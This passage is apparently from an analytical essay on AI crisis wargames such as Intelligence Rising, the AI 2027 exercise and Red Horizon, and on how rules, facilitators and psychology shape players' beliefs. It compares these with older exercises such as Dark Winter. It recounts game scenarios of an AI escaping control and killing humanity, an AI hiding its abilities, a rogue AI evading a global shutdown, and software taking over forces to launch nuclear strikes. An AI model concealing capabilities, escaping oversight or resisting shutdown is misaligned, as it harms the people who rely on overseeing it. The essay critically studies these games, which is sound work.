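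How well a government takeover worked in the games depended on the facilitators. They decided how easily a government could take over a company. They would also have had to decide whether the company's best researchers stayed on afterwards and whether a government close to war would be any more careful than a chief executive. The games suggest that players coordinate more easily when there are fewer independent teams, as one would expect, but they don't show that a real takeover would go well. The researchers, however, recommend only studying the option, which would take few resources.

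News coverage can omit how a game's rules shaped its outcome. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) opens with the claim that six years of these simulations validate growing alarm about runaway competition, although the designers had written the race into the rules. Gruetzemacher told Axios he would like the Trump administration to play because it would be great to help officials "realize that there has to be some sort of coordination". He may be right about coordination, but he had settled on the lesson before those officials had played.

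### A faster pace on purpose

When the designers wrote the first full version in 2019, they made AI progress faster than their own median estimates. They say they did this to leave players thinking that progress might be faster than they had expected. They also had a practical reason, which was that the rest of the world's politics still looks familiar if AI arrives within a few turns.

This is the clearest case in the published record of designers adjusting a game to change players' beliefs. They chose the speed for its effect on the players, although they thought a slower one was more likely.

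Gruetzemacher and colleagues reply that, "to our chagrin", the faster pace turned out to be more accurate. They also note that experts and professional forecasters in a 2022 tournament had underestimated progress on tests of AI capabilities. A player who left an early game expecting faster progress than before had therefore become more accurate.

This is a strong answer to the charge of exaggeration, at least for the speed of progress up to 2024. It is a weaker answer to the charge of steering, because the early players changed their minds in response to a setting that the designers didn't think was the most likely. The designers say they never meant to convince anyone that the game's timetable was accurate, but they did want it to affect what players expected. Being right about speed also doesn't make them right about the game's other numbers, such as the odds that a hurried AI system turns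 out to be unsafe, which events haven't tested in a comparable way.

### The Paris game

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* shows a facilitator at work in one session. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers met in Paris, with Gruetzemacher as moderator. About an hour in, when the simulated year was 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the world's most advanced chip factories are.

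Human-level AI then came within reach for 2027, but no team had spent anything on safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher warned that an AI catastrophe was inevitable in these conditions, and said the world might have a chance if the teams worked together. The teams kept racing, and one deployed a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe. The AI improved itself, escaped human control and killed everyone with a new form of nanotechnology.

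His remark about Taiwan was a ruling on the consequences of an action, which any facilitator has to make, although an expert on China might have ruled differently. His warning about catastrophe gave the players a rough idea of what would happen under the rules. His appeal to work together was advice, and it matched the lesson he wanted them to learn. This would be ordinary teaching in a class, but it would make the session hard to interpret as an experiment in how officials behave, because the facilitator kept telling the players what they ought to do.

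Still, the players ignored the facilitator and made their own decision to race, even if he was pushing them toward cooperation. The rules and his rulings then determined what racing led to.

TIME concludes that the game's creators expect extremely powerful AI within a few years and think it will very likely be dangerous, and that this view is "baked into the game's rules". This is mostly right. The technology tree leads to transformative AI, and the rules make an unsafe version fatal to everyone. But teams can make their AI safe and win, so the designers did not decide how the Paris game would end, only what would happen if teams neglected safety. Gruetzemacher told TIME he hoped the players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong".

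### Small risks over several turns

A designer can settle much of a game's ending with one modest-looking number. Take an invented game of five turns in which the facilitator rolls for a disaster in every turn, and the first disaster ends the game. If the chance is 20% per turn, the players get through all five turns with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance of a disaster is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

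or 67%. If the designer sets the chance at 5% instead, it is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or 23%. Over 43 games, the higher setting would produce about 29 disasters and the lower one about 10, even if the players behaved identically. A report on the first set might say that most games ended in catastrophe. Readers would naturally take this as a finding about human folly, when it came from a number the designer had picked.

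Length has a similar effect. At 5% per turn, a game of ten turns ends in disaster 40% of the time.

Intelligence Rising has no fixed chance of disaster per turn, and players can reduce the danger by doing safety research. But the risk still compounds when several teams deploy transformative AI at once, which often happens in the final turn. Each team rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 64% with two systems and 51% with three.

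Players will conclude that races are dangerous. That is true in this game, but it depends on the rule that one unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe. A designer who expected safe AI systems to contain an unsafe one would write a different rule, under which more competitors might make the world safer. Nobody knows which rule is closer to reality. A designer who leaves out the safety roll altogether is also making an argument, by suggesting that there is less to worry about.

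### The AI 2027 exercise

The AI Futures Project sets its exercise inside its own published forecast, *AI 2027*. The group's *About Us* page describes a four-hour game for 8 to 14 people. The group had run it more than 30 times when the page was written, and players included AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. Play starts in April 2027, when, in the story, an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy.

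The group says it starts the exercise in April 2027 because that is the last point at which the story in *AI 2027* feels anything like a robust prediction. It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene seriously before then, and that no company is likely to have good enough security to keep China out. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that about 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*. Because the exercise in turn begins from that story, agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation.

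Each round takes about half an hour and covers a few months. The AI's abilities grow at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*, whatever the players do in the early rounds. Steven Adler, an AI researcher, explains in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that the person playing the AI rolls dice to determine its aims. Adler rolled an AI that meant no harm but would put its own survival before humanity's good. Other players have rolled AIs that shared human aims or had a mixture of aims.

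Drawing the AI's aims at random is a concession to doubt, because an organiser who wanted to frighten people every time would hand out a hostile AI. It also leads to good stories. In one run, an AI with good intentions kept announcing that it was hiding its abilities, and its horrified allies assumed that it was plotting against them. But whoever writes the list of possible aims still sets the odds. If four of the six aims are dangerous, players will face a dangerous AI in two-thirds of runs on average.

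One player in two runs described how a change of premise affected the result. In his first game, the American government was far more competent and more worried about AI than he expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other game, China had the competent and worried government, the Americans behaved roughly as the players expected, and the AIs won easily.

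The premise about America resembles that of *AI 2040*, where America is wise "by narrative fiat" but other countries still have to behave believably, as Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

The player attributed the reversal to the United States' greater computing power and influence. The United States could offer China a share of the future in return for a pause, and China had good reason to accept. China had little to offer a leading American company that wasn't afraid, and it couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal.

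Two games are far too few to establish this, especially since the AI's aims were drawn at random each time. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have played more boldly, and play began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. The player also wondered whether real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games, where AI advisers could exploit quarrels among humans. Their persuasiveness depended partly on how the facilitators judged attempts at persuasion. Even so, the two games together are more informative than either alone, because someone who played only the first might have thought a pause was achievable, while the second alone might have left them with no hope of one.

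Governments have varied their exercises in the same way. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that officials gamed the American and Chinese positions against each other to see how the AI race might unfold "under different circumstances". The details are classified.

### The same engine with different passengers

Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes an adaptation of the AI 2027 exercise that 19 leaders of the animal-welfare movement played in Warsaw in September 2025. The organisers, who work for the welfare of all sentient beings, wrote a new scenario in which China was exporting an AI-run system for farming caged chickens to Africa. Players took the roles of governments, AI companies, meat producers, campaigners and others.

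In one run of the exercise, the campaigners' protests against the farming system barely affected consumers, some groups lost their tax-exempt status, and fear about food supplies displaced concern for animal welfare. By the last turn, the United States and China were heading for war. The organisers report that every run ended with this kind of escalation.

The players concluded that traditional campaigning would not have enough time to work in a world of rapidly advancing AI. They may be right, but the organisers had announced the arrival of AGI after the second of four rounds, which left slow methods little chance. The repeated slide towards war might show that great-power rivalry really would overwhelm everything else, or it might be what a game built around an AI race produces whatever new subject its organisers add. Sentient Futures says that next time it would require more of the players'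 actions to be about animals and fewer about the AI race. With that rule, the players might well reach a different conclusion about their movement's prospects.

Such variants could soon reach far more people. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* sets out the AI Futures Project's plan for an online version in which language models could play the other characters, without a human facilitator. The group hopes that millions of people will eventually play and better understand "the dynamics and risks involved". Contrary Research has a game inspired by *AI 2027* in which an AI game master decides every outcome, without dice. Players are told that the results depend on the quality of their strategy, but the results depend equally on what the AI model treats as good strategy. Players may also find the model harder to argue with than a professor across the table.

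### Room for surprise

Designers can defend these games by pointing out how little they control. Players can attempt almost anything, any plan can fail on a dice roll, and no two games are alike. In support, designers can cite Klabbers, who argues that the designer does the persuading in a game with rigid rules, whereas players in a free-form game organise the process themselves and persuade one another.

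There is some evidence that designers and facilitators don't fully determine the outcome. In some runs of the AI 2027 exercise, governments leave everything to the leading company, while in a few they fight a world war. A handful of Intelligence Rising games ended in the kind of coordination that the facilitators had hoped for. Players also resisted ideas that the designers considered plausible, such as one company growing rich enough to control the future. The facilitators changed their own minds about China and about the danger of war between countries racing to build AI, which they would have had no reason to do if the games had only repeated their opinions back to them.

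Dice and free choice make a game open in different ways. Dice vary the result from one game to the next, but the designer or the facilitator sets the odds. A bad roll may surprise everyone in the room even if the designer gave it a two-in-three chance. Free choice is more valuable because it lets players try things that nobody foresaw, but the facilitator decides whether they work, often within a minute or so. One participant in an AI Futures Project game wished he could trust the game to respond accurately to creative strategies, and felt that the game master's hurried judgements held it back.

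The facilitators' freedom also added variety to Intelligence Rising, because three people with different backgrounds ruled on similar moves in different ways. But they recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks and regularly compared notes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this limited the range of views and that their reflections aren't independent of one another. A facilitator who doubted that AI could escape human control, or who thought companies would behave better than governments, might have told quite different stories with the same cards.

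The organisers' choices also limit what can surprise players. Players may find that a treaty holds, that their rivals are more cautious than they feared, or that the AI is on their side. But in the AI 2027 exercise, the organisers have already decided how fast the AI improves, so players can't find that progress stalls for a decade for some technical reason.

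## How playing a crisis changes what participants believe

Playing through an invented crisis can make a participant think a real one is more likely, even though she knows the organisers made it up. Psychologists have found several ways this could happen. Most of their experiments used students and had nothing to do with AI, so they can't show how an exercise would affect a deputy secretary, but they give some idea of when playing a crisis is likely to change people's beliefs, and by how much.

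### Picturing the event

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated a Carter victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did, though neither group had learned anything new about the candidates.

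In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better record than the other students did. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well as picture it made no difference. Carroll attributed the results to the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge an event to be more likely when it comes to mind more easily.

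If ease is what matters, trying to imagine an event that is hard to picture should make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) tested this by asking people to imagine having a disease. Imagining it raised their estimate of their own risk when they could picture the symptoms easily, and lowered it when they couldn't.

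A newer experiment suggests that repetition adds to the effect. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* (2015), 22 people imagined some future events more often than others. They rated the often-imagined events 2.93 for plausibility on average, against 2.60 for the rest. The difference is modest and the sample is small. Together with the football result, this finding suggests that the effect is real but uneven.

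Participants in an AI exercise spend hours imagining a crisis that its designers describe to them. Hijacked cars in Los Angeles are much easier to imagine than an AI that kills everyone with a new form of nanotechnology, as in the Paris game. That ending might leave a sceptical player less worried than before.

What players read beforehand can also affect which explanations they think of. At its April 2025 session in Washington, IST introduced participants to its own research on AI risks, including malicious use, system failures and threats to cybersecurity, before giving them the scenario's ambiguous intelligence. People who have just read about AI failures will probably think of one sooner than a mistaken report or a dishonest employee.

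Newcomers need some preparation, and the background reading may be the fairest part of the exercise. Players can check a written argument and disagree with it, which is harder to do during a crisis that is already under way. But a questionnaire at the end of the session couldn't separate the effect of the reading from the effect of the play.

### Detail that makes a story likelier and less likely

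At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year.

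The invasion and suspension together can't be likelier than the suspension alone, because whenever both happen, the suspension happens. But the average estimate was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone, a more than threefold difference. In a similar test with 245 students, one group put the chance of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, while the other put the chance of such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake at 3.1%.

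Tversky and Kahneman suggest that when people estimate the chance of both an invasion and a diplomatic break, they start with an easier question, how likely the break would be after an invasion, and the answer raises their estimate. RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario has the same structure. Each step makes the next seem reasonable, so the story becomes more convincing as it gets longer, even though each added step makes the whole story less likely.

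The second group in the Istanbul experiment may not simply have blundered. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted himself. Those who saw the bare question may not have thought of Poland at all, in which case 0.14% was too low and the detailed version corrected an oversight. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was further from the truth. An AI scenario could likewise make an unlikely story seem more credible than it is, or remind officials of a path to disaster they had overlooked.

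Organisers can reduce the risk of error by asking players for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. The error rate fell to 25% when they asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, and to 11% when students also had to estimate first how many were over 55. A facilitator could ask players to think of 100 possible futures, count those with AI agents capable of the attack, and then count how many of those include an escape.

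People who fear AI catastrophe know about this problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known, discusses the Istanbul experiment in *Burdensome Details* and warns of futurists who produce "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories".

### Getting lost in a story

A story can also change people's general beliefs, even when it is poor evidence for them. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) reports four experiments. In the first, 97 students read a true account of a psychiatric patient stabbing a small girl to death in a shopping mall. They then answered questions about how likely violence was and how absorbed they had been in the story, a state the researchers call transportation.

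Readers who were more absorbed in the story scored 11.35 on an index of how likely they thought violence was, compared with 10.26 for less absorbed readers. They also tended to favour tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. A single murder is almost no evidence on either question. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made no reliable difference.

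These first results were correlations, and people who already feared violence might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 other students and found that their earlier beliefs didn't predict how absorbed they became. In the fourth experiment, which used a different story, some of the 258 students received instructions designed to make them less absorbed. Those instructions also reduced the story's influence on their beliefs. In the second experiment, 69 readers went back and circled passages that rang false, and the more absorbed ones circled fewer, which may help explain why absorption matters.

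Later research has mostly supported this. The review *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 76 articles, which found that people more absorbed in a story hold beliefs and attitudes closer to the story's. Another meta-analysis found that stories meet less resistance than other messages even when their persuasive purpose is obvious. This is a problem for the argument that audiences can make allowances for open advocacy, since they may make smaller allowances for a story than for a speech.

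Disclaimers may not help much either. In one experiment the review describes, participants read about a student dropping out of school. The story affected their views on why students drop out, even among those told that the case wasn't typical. Readers are also more likely to believe fiction's general claims than the details of its setting. A player who knows that robots haven't killed 26 people in Los Angeles may still go home believing that governments can't contain rogue AI agents.

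In the review, stories changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour more than other messages did over time, but their advantage for beliefs wasn't statistically significant. In one comparison, statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. If exercises work the same way, an official might leave with a stronger wish to act but much the same estimate of the danger.

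Unlike readers, players keep stopping to argue. This might protect them from accepting the scenario uncritically, depending on what they argue about. Green and Appel point out that absorbed audiences sometimes argue with the characters while accepting the story. Similarly, players who argue for an hour over whether the president should cut off the power aren't asking whether the AI could have escaped.

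### Speaking for a role

In an experiment Irving Janis and Bert King reported in 1954, students who improvised a talk in favour of an assigned view moved further toward it than students who only listened, on two of the three topics tested. Having to find reasons for a view seems to make it more convincing. In research on fiction, Green and Appel similarly report that people who identify with a character temporarily adopt the character's outlook and goals, and that this can change their attitudes.

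Role-play alone shouldn't bring everyone in an AI exercise to the same opinion about policy. Someone playing the head of an AI company practises finding reasons to go faster, while someone playing the president's safety adviser practises finding reasons to stop. But all the players have to treat the crisis as real, so that premise is the one position they all argue from.

Adler, who played the rogue AI in a run of the AI 2027 exercise, wrote in June 2025 that it had changed how he thought about AI risk. Other players took the roles of the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Adler particularly valued learning what it is like "to try to succeed as a misaligned AI". A player in that role has to look for gaps in the humans' defences, and any he finds may also exist outside the game.

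Adler says, though, that he already shared the organisers' belief that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. He hardly needed persuading that the game's premise was possible. He also admits that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would be. That would make the game's AI less dangerous than a real one, but a human player also brings ambition and a wish to win, which a real AI might not have.

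Another player's story shows how a game's result can become part of an argument. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant in an AI 2027 exercise in Washington recalls that the AI openly went rogue and the players shut down AI systems around the world. The shutdown took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. "We lost," the participant writes, and goes on to argue that a single rogue superintelligence could be fatal to humanity.

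The defeat was a forecast the players made in a discussion at the end, though a reader could easily take it for the outcome of a test. They largely agreed that the hidden AI would probably find some way to outmanoeuvre everyone, which hours of play had just made easy to imagine. The same participant drew another lesson that doesn't depend on this forecast and that anyone can examine without having played. By unplugging everything, the players had also disabled the AI systems that might have helped them fight the rogue one.

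### When fear leads to action

Some exercises are frightening, sometimes more than the players expected. Red Horizon is a crisis exercise for senior leaders in which up to 70 people form American, Chinese, Russian and NATO teams. According to *Race Against the AI*, an essay from Harvard's Davis Center, the American team's computer crashed during the 2018 exercise and AI software took over the team's forces. The software's goal was to win, so it began a nuclear first strike on Russia and China.

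The American players saw missile paths all over the screen and a clock counting down from 50 seconds. A specialist cancelled the launches one at a time and finished with about five seconds left. "It was terrifying," said Will Weinfield, one of the players, who said they hadn't arrived "thinking Skynet was possible" (Skynet is the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films). The other three teams knew nothing about it until the debrief.

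Psychologists have studied the effects of fear mostly through health campaigns. The largest meta-analysis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the more frightening message would score higher than one who didn't about 58% of the time.

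The average effect was roughly twice as large when the message also assured people they could do something that would work (about 0.43 versus 0.21). Intense fear was no more effective than moderate fear, though only 21 samples tested this. Messages calling for a single action worked better than those calling for a lasting habit. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

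Other researchers are less confident. *Threatening communication* (2013), by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, included only experiments that varied the threat and people's ability to deal with it independently, and measured what people actually did. Only six studies qualified, and in those a greater threat changed behaviour only when people also had an effective way to respond. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024), a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. The one study that measured behaviour found no effect on how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

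Warnings that fear appeals can backfire rest on the theory that frightened people try to control either the danger or their own fear. If they see no useful way to reduce the danger, they may deny it or stop listening. *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, a paper on childhood vaccination, accepts that fear appeals generally work but notes that these defensive reactions may be most common among the people most at risk. The evidence that fear appeals backfire is weaker than the theory suggests, but there is good reason to think they work better when they also give people something to do about the danger.

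AI exercises don't always provide that. After the IST session, Peter Huang, a participant, said there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for any of the contingencies. He also thought it seemed impossible to write a plan covering them all. According to the theory, those conditions lead people to give up, but Huang concluded that such workshops were a valuable starting point.

An official also has less control over the danger than a patient who can get vaccinated the same day, because she can't negotiate a treaty with China on her own. The health studies may therefore overstate what fear will achieve in government. They also imply that an organiser who frightens officials should offer them a workable response. This is sensible advice for anyone running a drill, but it is equally useful to an organiser who wants to promote a policy they already favour.

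### How people learn from the same experiences

Organisers can reply that people also learn through these effects. Officials who have never pictured a danger may be underestimating it, and making it easier to imagine could make their judgement more accurate. People can understand a projection without being able to use it. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* describes how futures without precedent demand more imagination and may therefore fail to influence decisions.

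The forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* gives a first-person account of this problem. The writer found Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022, but "it didn't feel that real", and the writer did little about it. A real incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face finally changed this. If the arguments were already good enough in 2022, an exercise might have prompted the writer to act years earlier. But the incident also gave new evidence about what AI systems do, which an invented crisis can't provide.

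Even Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

Role-play is also better than a briefing at showing how a rival might reason. American officials can learn from a briefing that China would resent a ban on chip exports, but the player in China's seat has to decide how to respond, and may discover that a move Washington considered defensive looks like preparation for an attack. At the IST session, participants represented China as well as the CIA and the State Department. How well role-play works depends on how well the players know the people they represent, and the Intelligence Rising facilitators had already found that many Western players were uneasy in Chinese roles.

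### What a change of mind leaves open

Suppose two officials each put the chance of a serious loss of control within ten years at 5% before an exercise and 20% after it. One changed her estimate because a colleague who runs a power grid explained that disconnecting it from the internet would take days. The other remembers a countdown clock from the exercise. A questionnaire would record the same change for both, although the first official learned a relevant fact and the second may only have been frightened.

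Probability theory gives a standard for how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the belief is false)

To justify moving from a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) to a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4), an official would need evidence that is nearly five times as likely if loss of control is coming as if it isn't. The colleague's remark about the grid might be evidence, but weaker than that. The scripted attack shouldn't change the odds at all, because the players would have seen it either way.

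This standard is too strict in one respect. It assumes that people have already worked out everything that follows from what they know, and nobody has. A player may realise during an exercise that two plans she relies on both need the same telephone network. She has received no new evidence, but she is right to change her mind. An observer can easily mistake that kind of insight for the effect of a vivid story.

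The deliberately fast pace of Intelligence Rising turned out to be correct, but a correct belief doesn't show that the exercise taught it honestly. Participants can also draw a false conclusion from an honest lesson, for instance if the expert on the power grid was mistaken.

The players' reaction in Red Horizon reveals little, because the American team would have been equally terrified whether the organisers had planned the AI's takeover or the software had really malfunctioned. The Davis Center essay leaves it unclear which happened. A planned takeover would show the players only what the organisers could imagine, while a real malfunction would be a small piece of evidence that a fault can give control to a program with a dangerously simple goal, even if this one commanded only imaginary missiles.

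Direct evidence on how AI games change beliefs is limited, consisting mostly of accounts by players who chose to write about the experience and facilitators' recollections, such as those Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected. Neither can show what the same people would have believed after a good briefing instead.

Three of the four teams in Red Horizon spent the same afternoon without encountering the AI, so they could have served as a comparison group for the Americans, who did encounter it. Before the debrief, the organisers could have asked all the players how likely they thought an accidental launch by an AI was. A higher estimate from the Americans would have suggested that the countdown had changed their minds, but it would not have shown whether they had learned anything from it.

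## How earlier crisis exercises were used to win policy

AI crisis exercises are too recent for anyone to know whether their warnings will prove right. But American officials have acted out other fictional disasters for decades, and critics accused several of those exercises of spreading fear or confirming what the sponsor already believed. The organisers' assumptions in these older exercises can be compared with the research of the time and with later events.

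### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, a group that included former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, and acted as the National Security Council in a simulated smallpox attack. The organisers were a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University, the research institutes CSIS and ANSER, and an Oklahoma institute for preventing terrorism. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president.

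The script of *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001) contains the briefings that the players heard. It opens on 9 December 2002, when laboratories have confirmed 20 cases of smallpox in Oklahoma City and doctors suspect 30 more in three states. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so somebody has presumably released it. The disease has no treatment and kills at least 30% of those who catch it. About 80% of Americans are susceptible, and the country has 12 million doses of vaccine. Iraqi troops have also moved towards Kuwait. In his scripted opening remarks, Nunn calls it reasonable to assume that the attack is related to a possible American deployment there, but allows that it might not be.

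The players failed to contain the outbreak. According to *Smallpox Attack Exaggerated*, a critical Fox News column, the game reached three million cases and one million deaths within two months. It ended with riots and a discussion of martial law.

O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) explain in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that they wanted to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face in an attack, a more modest aim than predicting one. O'Toole and Inglesby also played health officials who briefed the players, so the players got many of their facts about smallpox from the exercise's designers.

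### Ten infections or three

One of those facts was how many people each patient infects. The players read in O'Toole's slides that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others, and that low immunity, travel and city life would now help the disease spread.

The arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg made this number central to his critique. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, reports that the exercise used a transmission rate of 10, when the historical average was 3. The difference sounds manageable until it compounds. Suppose an attack infects 3,000 people and nobody contains the outbreak:

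| New cases | Ten infections each | Three infections each |
|---|---|---|
| First cases | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Second generation | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| Third generation | 300,000 | 27,000 |
| Fourth generation | 3,000,000 | 81,000 |

After three further generations, the higher rate produces 37 times as many new cases. Illness follows infection by about two weeks, so all this can happen in roughly the two months the game covered.

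Most published estimates were closer to Leitenberg's figure than to the designers'. Late in 2001, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, most of them at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), assumed three infections per patient in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*. A later model, *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination*, treats two to five as plausible for historic smallpox. The highest published range comes from *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan*, which uses 6.87 and cites an earlier estimate of 4.52 to 10.1. Ten was at the top of the published range, and the slide's 13 to 20 was above it.

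The designers had some excuse, because no single transmission rate is correct. The review *Transmission patterns of smallpox* points out that the rate depends on circumstances such as vaccination levels, and that much of the early spread often happens before anyone recognises the outbreak. The briefing mentioned a patient in a German hospital who infected 30 people without leaving his room. A rate of ten is easiest to defend for those first days and much harder to defend for the third generation of cases, when doctors would recognise the disease and be isolating patients.

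The rate also determines how well the players have to do. An outbreak shrinks only if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, so the share of infections that they must prevent is more than

1 − 1/(infections per patient)

To stop an outbreak from growing, officials must prevent 67% of infections if each case would otherwise infect three people, 90% if it would infect ten, and 95% if it would infect twenty. Leitenberg writes that inflated rates "assure a disastrous outcome" whatever the players do. That is a little too strong, since preventing nine infections in ten is possible, but officials with 12 million doses and a late start had very little chance of doing so.

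An unchecked smallpox outbreak would still be catastrophic at the lower rate. *Estimates of cumulative total smallpox cases after 365 days without any interventions*, a table published with the CDC model, starts with 1,000 infected people who each infect three others. The total reaches about 6,400 cases after 30 days, 448,000 after 90 and 222 million after 180. But the lower rate leaves time to respond. Meltzer and colleagues found that an outbreak starting with 100 infected people could end after a year and about 4,200 cases if health workers quarantined a quarter of patients with symptoms each day and vaccination cut transmission by a third.

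Past outbreaks had required a median of 2,155 vaccine doses per case. At that rate, 4,200 cases would need about 9 million doses, fewer than the Dark Winter players had. An attack that infected thousands at the start would probably need far more, so the designers' broad conclusion that the country was short of vaccine still holds after the correction. It is less clear whether the exercise would still have led to riots and martial law. A second run with a transmission rate of three could have tested this.

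### Whether terrorists could have done it

Leitenberg also objected to how easily the attackers got their weapon. The players heard that once somebody had the virus, growing and spreading it posed no major technical problems. Leitenberg replied that an attacker has to obtain the right strain, handle it, grow it properly, store it while scaling up production, and then disperse it. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had spent four years trying to make biological weapons and failed. A former head of a Western biodefence laboratory told Leitenberg that skilled microbiologists who had never worked with viruses would need about five years to grow smallpox, and that a less competent group would need "10 years to never".

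The dispute continued over Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise in which an al-Qaida splinter group makes smallpox powder. O'Toole and Randall Larsen, two of its principal creators, defended the premise by citing a Pentagon project called BACUS. O'Toole said that about four people, only one of them trained in biology, had made a harmless stand-in for anthrax with equipment bought online.

Leitenberg answers that the team had eight to ten people on site, one with a doctorate in microbiology, and that four or five weapons specialists checked their work. The Pentagon needed the team to succeed because it wanted to find out whether such a laboratory would produce detectable signs. The team also grew a bacterium, which is much easier than growing a virus. If he has the facts right, the project offers almost no support for the smallpox scenario.

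Gerald Epstein gave Congress a better argument in February 2005. He said that defences take years to build and that the rapid spread of biotechnology would inevitably bring such weapons within terrorists' reach, so what terrorists could do that year mattered less. Leitenberg replied that "inevitably" is longer than "several" years. Organisers of AI exercises also ask officials to prepare for abilities that don't exist yet, so their case depends on a forecast of the technology too.

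### Half a million vaccinations

In December 2002, President Bush announced a programme to vaccinate Americans against smallpox. The Dark Winter exercise was one of several influences. According to Scientific American, the plan rested partly on mathematical models and mock scenarios, of which Dark Winter was the gravest. But according to the exercise's script, the CDC had already ordered 40 million doses, so officials were worried before anyone played. The attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that followed would have alarmed them without any exercise.

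*How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?* (Rose, 2006) describes the vaccination programme that followed. The government planned to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers in 30 days and then up to 10 million people, including police officers and firefighters. After nearly a month, health departments had given 7,000 doses. Unions objected that workers harmed by the vaccine had no proper compensation, and then doctors began reporting inflammation of the heart muscle in some recipients. By the end of 2003, about 39,000 people had been vaccinated, 8% of the first target, and the programme had stalled. CDC officials maintained that this was enough for a credible response to an outbreak, and that the planning would help in other emergencies.

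Biodefence as a whole received much more federal support. According to the foreword to Leitenberg's monograph, federal spending on it reached almost $30 billion within four years and was approved with hardly any analysis of the threat.

No smallpox attack has followed the exercise. Its general warning about biological attacks came true within months, when the anthrax letters arrived, though anthrax doesn't spread from person to person as smallpox does. The FBI eventually blamed the letters on a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Leitenberg had argued that natural disease deserved more worry than bioterrorism, and COVID-19 supported his argument in 2020, a few months after another exercise, Event 201, had simulated a coronavirus pandemic.

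### RAND's cyber exercises

RAND ran its first "Day After" exercises on cyberspace from January to June 1995, using a method it had developed in studies of nuclear proliferation. According to Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996), the Pentagon office responsible for command and communications sponsored them, and the players included executives from telephone and computer companies as well as security officials. RAND describes the project as an effort to help build a lasting national consensus on a strategy for information warfare.

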